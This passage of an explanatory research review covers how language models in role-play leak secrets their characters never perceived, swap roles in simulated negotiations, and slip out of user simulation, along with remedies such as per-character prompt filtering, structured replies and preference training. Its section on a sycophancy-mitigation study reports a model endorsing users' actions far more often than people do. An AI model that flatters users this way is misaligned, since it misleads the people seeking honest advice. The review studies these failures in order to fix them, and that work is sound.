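Zhang ran the same scenes on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, and on six proprietary models. In all the scenes below, the companion asked what the speakers had said. Permitted use is the share of replies that passed on speech the character could understand.

| | Net use, foreign speech | Net use, unheard speech | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 open-weight models | 82 | 87 | 88% |
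| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 99.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 99.0% |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked secrets while still almost always passing on what the character was allowed to know. Zhang concludes that models can learn this boundary. These models can keep to it, but the results don't show whether that ability comes from training on similar scenes, more general training in following instructions, or something else.

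Reasoning may account for some of the gap. The open-weight models ran with thinking switched off. Three of the proprietary models, including both Claude models, don't allow that, so they ran at their lowest reasoning setting. When Zhang raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to high reasoning effort, its net use for foreign speech fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points, while its permitted use stayed at 100%. So training might teach a model to respect the boundary directly, or to reason in a way that catches the leak.

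### Secrets that depend on the layout

How often some models leaked secrets depended on the prompt. Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the first experiment but at no more than 4 in the second, which described the scene in a shorter format. To find the cause, Zhang moved parts of the first prompt into the second, one at a time.

Changing only the arrangement of the scene data in the prompt raised Gemma-4-31B's net use from 0 to about 62 points, and to 96 on a new set of scenes. Qwen3.8-27B's net use rose from 9 to 68 points when Zhang changed only the description of the character, and the new scenes gave almost the same result. For Falcon-H1-34B, changing the wording of the question raised net use from 31 to 100 points.

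Four of the proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point even when Zhang changed all the parts at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13.

This sensitivity to layout can distort measurements of the effect of training. A fine-tuned model could appear to have learned discretion only because the test uses the same layout as its training data, or to have lost it because the layout is new. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs several layouts, including some absent from the training data.

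More explicit instructions helped unevenly. Adding a sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language lowered net use by 32.7 points on average, but net use stayed between 39 and 69 for six of the 11 models. A general rule that characters know only what they could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points and permitted use by 9.

### Showing each character only its own view

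The most effective remedy in Zhang's study was to keep the secret out of the prompt. If software already records what each character can see and hear, it can build a separate version of the scene for each one. Each version keeps the events that character perceived and replaces the rest with whatever the character could still observe. If Alex hides a glove where a character can't see it, the software writes in that character's prompt only that Alex appears to put something away.

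With this *character view*, average net use across speech, actions and messages fell from 60.7 points to zero in the open-weight models. Permitted use didn't decline, and the hidden facts no longer affected where characters searched.

Deleting the hidden events completely also stopped the leaks, but it removed the parts that characters could observe. For example, a character who watched someone send a private message should be able to say that a message was sent. When characters in four models were asked about an event they had partly observed, they mentioned the observable part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the character view.

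Asking the model to do the filtering was less reliable. In one version, the model first listed what the character could perceive, then answered from that list. This cut net use in the first experiment by 64.7% and barely affected permitted use. Gemma-4-31B and three other models wrote accurate lists and leaked almost nothing. But in 39% to 93% of cases, six models listed speech the character had not heard as something it had heard, and the list then gave no protection against leaks.

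In another version, the model wrote a filtered scene for the character before answering. This removed many permitted facts along with the secrets, and characters' use of private messages they were allowed to draw on fell by 41.2 points. For example, Qwen3.8-27B replaced a Japanese sentence with a note that Casey had said something in Japanese, even for a character who understood Japanese.

The character view works only if the record behind it is correct. If the software wrongly records that Reeve was standing next to Agnes, his prompt will contain the whisper and he may well repeat it. Each of Zhang's scenes also contains one hidden fact. In a longer scene, the secret could come up again in someone's later remark, private thought or profile, and the software would have to find each copy.

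### Customers who talk like hotel staff

A filter can't prevent role swaps, because characters need to see what their partners say. In *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), models played a prisoner and a guard. Depending on the model, between 1.5% and 90.5% of conversations failed because a model switched roles or spoke out of turn.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at the software company Salesforce studied the error in more detail in *Echoing* (2025). They had one model act for a customer and another for a seller in hotel bookings, car sales and industrial purchasing. Each model had private instructions and its own goals and software tools. For example, the customer might know its budget, while the hotel could look up its rooms and prices. Every conversation had two speakers, so the results don't cover groups.

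The study paired 22 customer models, some of them the same model at different reasoning settings, with three seller models. The 66 pairings produced more than 2,500 conversations. In one conversation, a hotel confirms a booking for a Mr Smith. The customer, who is supposed to represent Mr Smith, replies by confirming the booking again and adds, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In another, a buyer looking for battery cells sends the supplier a formal offer to sell battery cells.

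Some models swapped roles far more often than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash swapped roles in 64% to 73% of conversations, depending on the type of deal. GPT-4o did so in 58% of car sales but only 17% of industrial purchases, and GPT-5 did so in 2% to 10% of conversations. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have different rates.

The swaps rarely stopped a deal. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for swaps only in those. A test that checked only whether the customer got a room would have missed the problem. In one car sale, the customer acts as if it worked for the dealer, offering to include a backup camera and proposing a total price, and the dealer accepts.

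Models swapped roles only slightly less often with reasoning (32.8% of conversations) than without it (37.7%), and the rate was almost identical at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The published reasoning is mostly about finishing the task and rarely includes a check of which role the model is playing.

The researchers also explicitly told the model playing the customer that it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's success. This lowered the rate for some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate remained high.

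### Counting and timing the swaps

Shekkizhar and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each conversation contained a role swap, but the measured rate varies with the judge. On the same sample, GPT-4o found swaps in 28.0% of conversations, Claude Haiku in 40.9% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. The researchers infer that their own rates may be too low.

The check against human reviewers suggests that GPT-4o's rate is about right. The published results are consistent with a sample of 90 conversations, 45 of which GPT-4o had flagged. People disagreed with six of those flags and found two swaps that GPT-4o had missed. At those error rates, if GPT-4o flags 28% of conversations, people would find swaps in about 27% or 28%, so the other judges probably flag too many.

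Swaps usually came late, at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that models lose track of their instructions as a conversation grows. But conversations with swaps lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so turn seven or eight is also when the two sides tend to settle the deal. In both published hotel examples, the customer swaps roles as the two sides complete the booking. The natural next line is then a confirmation, which usually comes from the hotel in the text that models learn from.

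If the length of the negotiation is the problem, reminding the model of its role every few turns should help. If closing the deal is the problem, the training data needs examples of customers who thank the hotel and leave. Researchers could test which explanation is right by lengthening some negotiations without letting either side agree.

A medical consultation produced fewer role swaps overall than the commercial conversations. Only GPT-5, the Gemini 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B swapped roles there, but Llama did so in 30% of conversations, compared with an average of 11.5% in the commercial ones. A model may therefore swap roles more often in one setting than in another. In one published example, a patient played by Gemini 2.5 Flash starts interpreting its own blood sugar readings for the doctor and addresses the doctor as the patient.

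### Making the model name its role

The best fix required each reply to start with a short description of the speaker's role, followed by the message. The software passed only the message to the other speaker. With this format, role swaps fell to about 9%.

It probably helps because the model writes "customer agent" just before the message, so the message has to follow from those words. By contrast, in Kong and colleagues' test with Harry and Malfoy, opening with a disagreement seemed to commit the model to a falsehood in the rest of the reply.

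Comparing the rate for structured replies with the overall rates of 32.8% and 37.7% overstates the fall. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested structured replies only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models had trouble combining this format with tools. The overall rates include Gemini 2.5 Flash, which swapped roles most often, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 already had low rates without structured replies.

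Reminding models of their role failed when the software put the reminder in their own earlier messages. It added a note about the speaker's identity every few turns, and the models treated the note as part of how they were supposed to write. One model playing a customer offered the hotel more help with its upcoming visit, then wrote a heading about reasserting its identity, followed by "You are a customer agent."

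### Trained to be the assistant

Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that general post-training contributes to role swaps. Developers train models to serve people, so a model playing a customer takes the side of the conversation it was trained on least. Consistent with this, models playing customers swapped roles more often than those playing sellers.

That comparison is weak evidence, however. Only three models played sellers, and the researchers had chosen them partly because they rarely swapped, so the difference may come from the models and not the roles. The Llama 3.1 models also had low average rates in commercial conversations (11.5% for the smaller and 9.1% for the larger). If these were the usual chat versions, they had been through assistant training too, which counts against a simple version of the explanation.

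Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, come closer to isolating the effect of training. They took a version of Llama 3 8B that was only pretrained and fine-tuned it on about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They trained their model, UserLM-8b, to write the person's messages rather than the assistant's replies. Meta trained Llama 3 8B Instruct as an assistant from the same pretrained model.

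Naous and colleagues tested whether models stayed in the user's role, using 2,000 conversations per model. In each conversation, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. The model under test then wrote the user's next message. If that message offered an answer, the researchers counted it as slipping into the assistant's role.

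| | Training | Kept the user's role |
|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | People's messages | 93.95% |
| USP-8b | People's messages, from a smaller collection | 98.05% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Assistant | 63.25% |
| GPT-4o mini | Assistant | 80.20% |
| GPT-4o | Assistant | 38.85% |

The first three models share a pretrained starting point, so the gap of 31 to 35 points between them comes from post-training. The role a model practises in training evidently affects how well it keeps that role later. But the table has no score for the pretrained model, so it can't show whether assistant training made role swaps more common, training on people's messages made them rarer, or both.

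The test also covers only one symptom, so a simulated user that changes the subject passes. An answer may not be an error either, because a real person who sets a quiz question might know the answer and give it. Still, the assistants were instructed to play the user, and GPT-4o offered an answer in about 61% of conversations.

Assistant training also seems hard to undo. When Naous and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to the Instruct model instead, it predicted real people's messages less well. This suggests that a developer who wants one model to play both an innkeeper and her guests should train it on several roles early, before it specializes in one. UserLM-8b learned only the user's role, and nobody tested it as a named character or in a group.

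### Preference training that created a role swap and then reduced it

Training on personal advice produced one clear change in role confusion. To make models less quick to side with users, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B to consider the other people in a user's account of a conflict and prefer replies that all of them would accept. After this training, the model sometimes answered as one of those people, describing how the user had hurt its feelings.

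This is similar to the role swap, except that the model spoke as a character in the user's story rather than as its conversation partner. Each exchange had one user and one reply, but the cause also applies to role-play.

As in *ACTOR*, the researchers used DPO with an added SFT term on the preferred reply, weighted by α. They trained the model with different values of α and tested each version on 1,000 requests for advice. With α at 0, which is ordinary DPO, the model answered as a character in 0.6% of replies. The rate rose to 1.8% with α at 0.5 and 12.9% with α at 0.8.

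Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training objective causes this, but the training data probably contributes too. To get replies that challenged the user, they prompted the model to respond from the point of view of each person in the story. Some of the preferred replies may have been in the voice of someone in the story, and the SFT term would then have trained the model to reproduce that voice.

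Setting α to 0 would have avoided most of the problem, but the model would have kept flattering users. At that setting, it endorsed users' actions in 80.2% of the replies that took a clear position, compared with 52.7% for people. At α = 0.5, it endorsed them in 57.3%.

The researchers instead added another round of preference training. They sampled new replies, used a frozen copy of the model to sort them by whether they spoke as an assistant or as someone in the story, and marked the assistant replies as preferred. The share of replies in the wrong voice fell from 26.7% to 4.9% when users announced harmful plans, and from 3.4% to 0.6% when they asked for general advice. The rate at which the model endorsed users barely changed for harmful plans and rose by less than four points for general advice, so the second round kept nearly all the benefit of the first.

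This shows that a fairly short round of training can reduce one kind of role confusion. It doesn't show that DPO would work on a model whose role is less established, because training here returned the model to the assistant's voice it had used before, while Silas's voice would be new to it. The result also depends on a language model's judgement of who is speaking.

### Filtering or training

The evidence favours filtering secrets that a character never heard out of that character's prompt. This reduced leaks to zero in 11 models without retraining, and it doesn't depend on a model recognising a new layout. But it requires a separate call for each character, since the prompt for a whole script would contain every secret.

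Filtering also can't help with secrets a character is supposed to have. Silas knows where the letter is and must lie to protect it, so his prompt has to include the hiding place. Whether he keeps the secret depends on the model. The same is true of knowledge stored in the weights, such as facts about penicillin that Reeve might mention, because no change to the prompt will remove it.

Training is still worth trying for these cases and for developers without a reliable record of who heard what. Zhang trained no models, but the heard and unheard versions of a scene could supply pairs with reversed preferences, like the two about the flour bin. Varying the layout would make a model less likely to learn the rule for only one format. A reward for agreeing with the profile would miss such leaks.

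To reduce role swaps, a developer could combine structured replies with a preference round like the one Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used. The model would write several lines for Silas, and a judge would prefer those that only Silas could say. This should be easy when his partner is an innkeeper, but harder when his partner is another coachman. Both men would talk about horses and bad roads, so the judge could tell their lines apart only by remembering which of them had driven in from Leeds.
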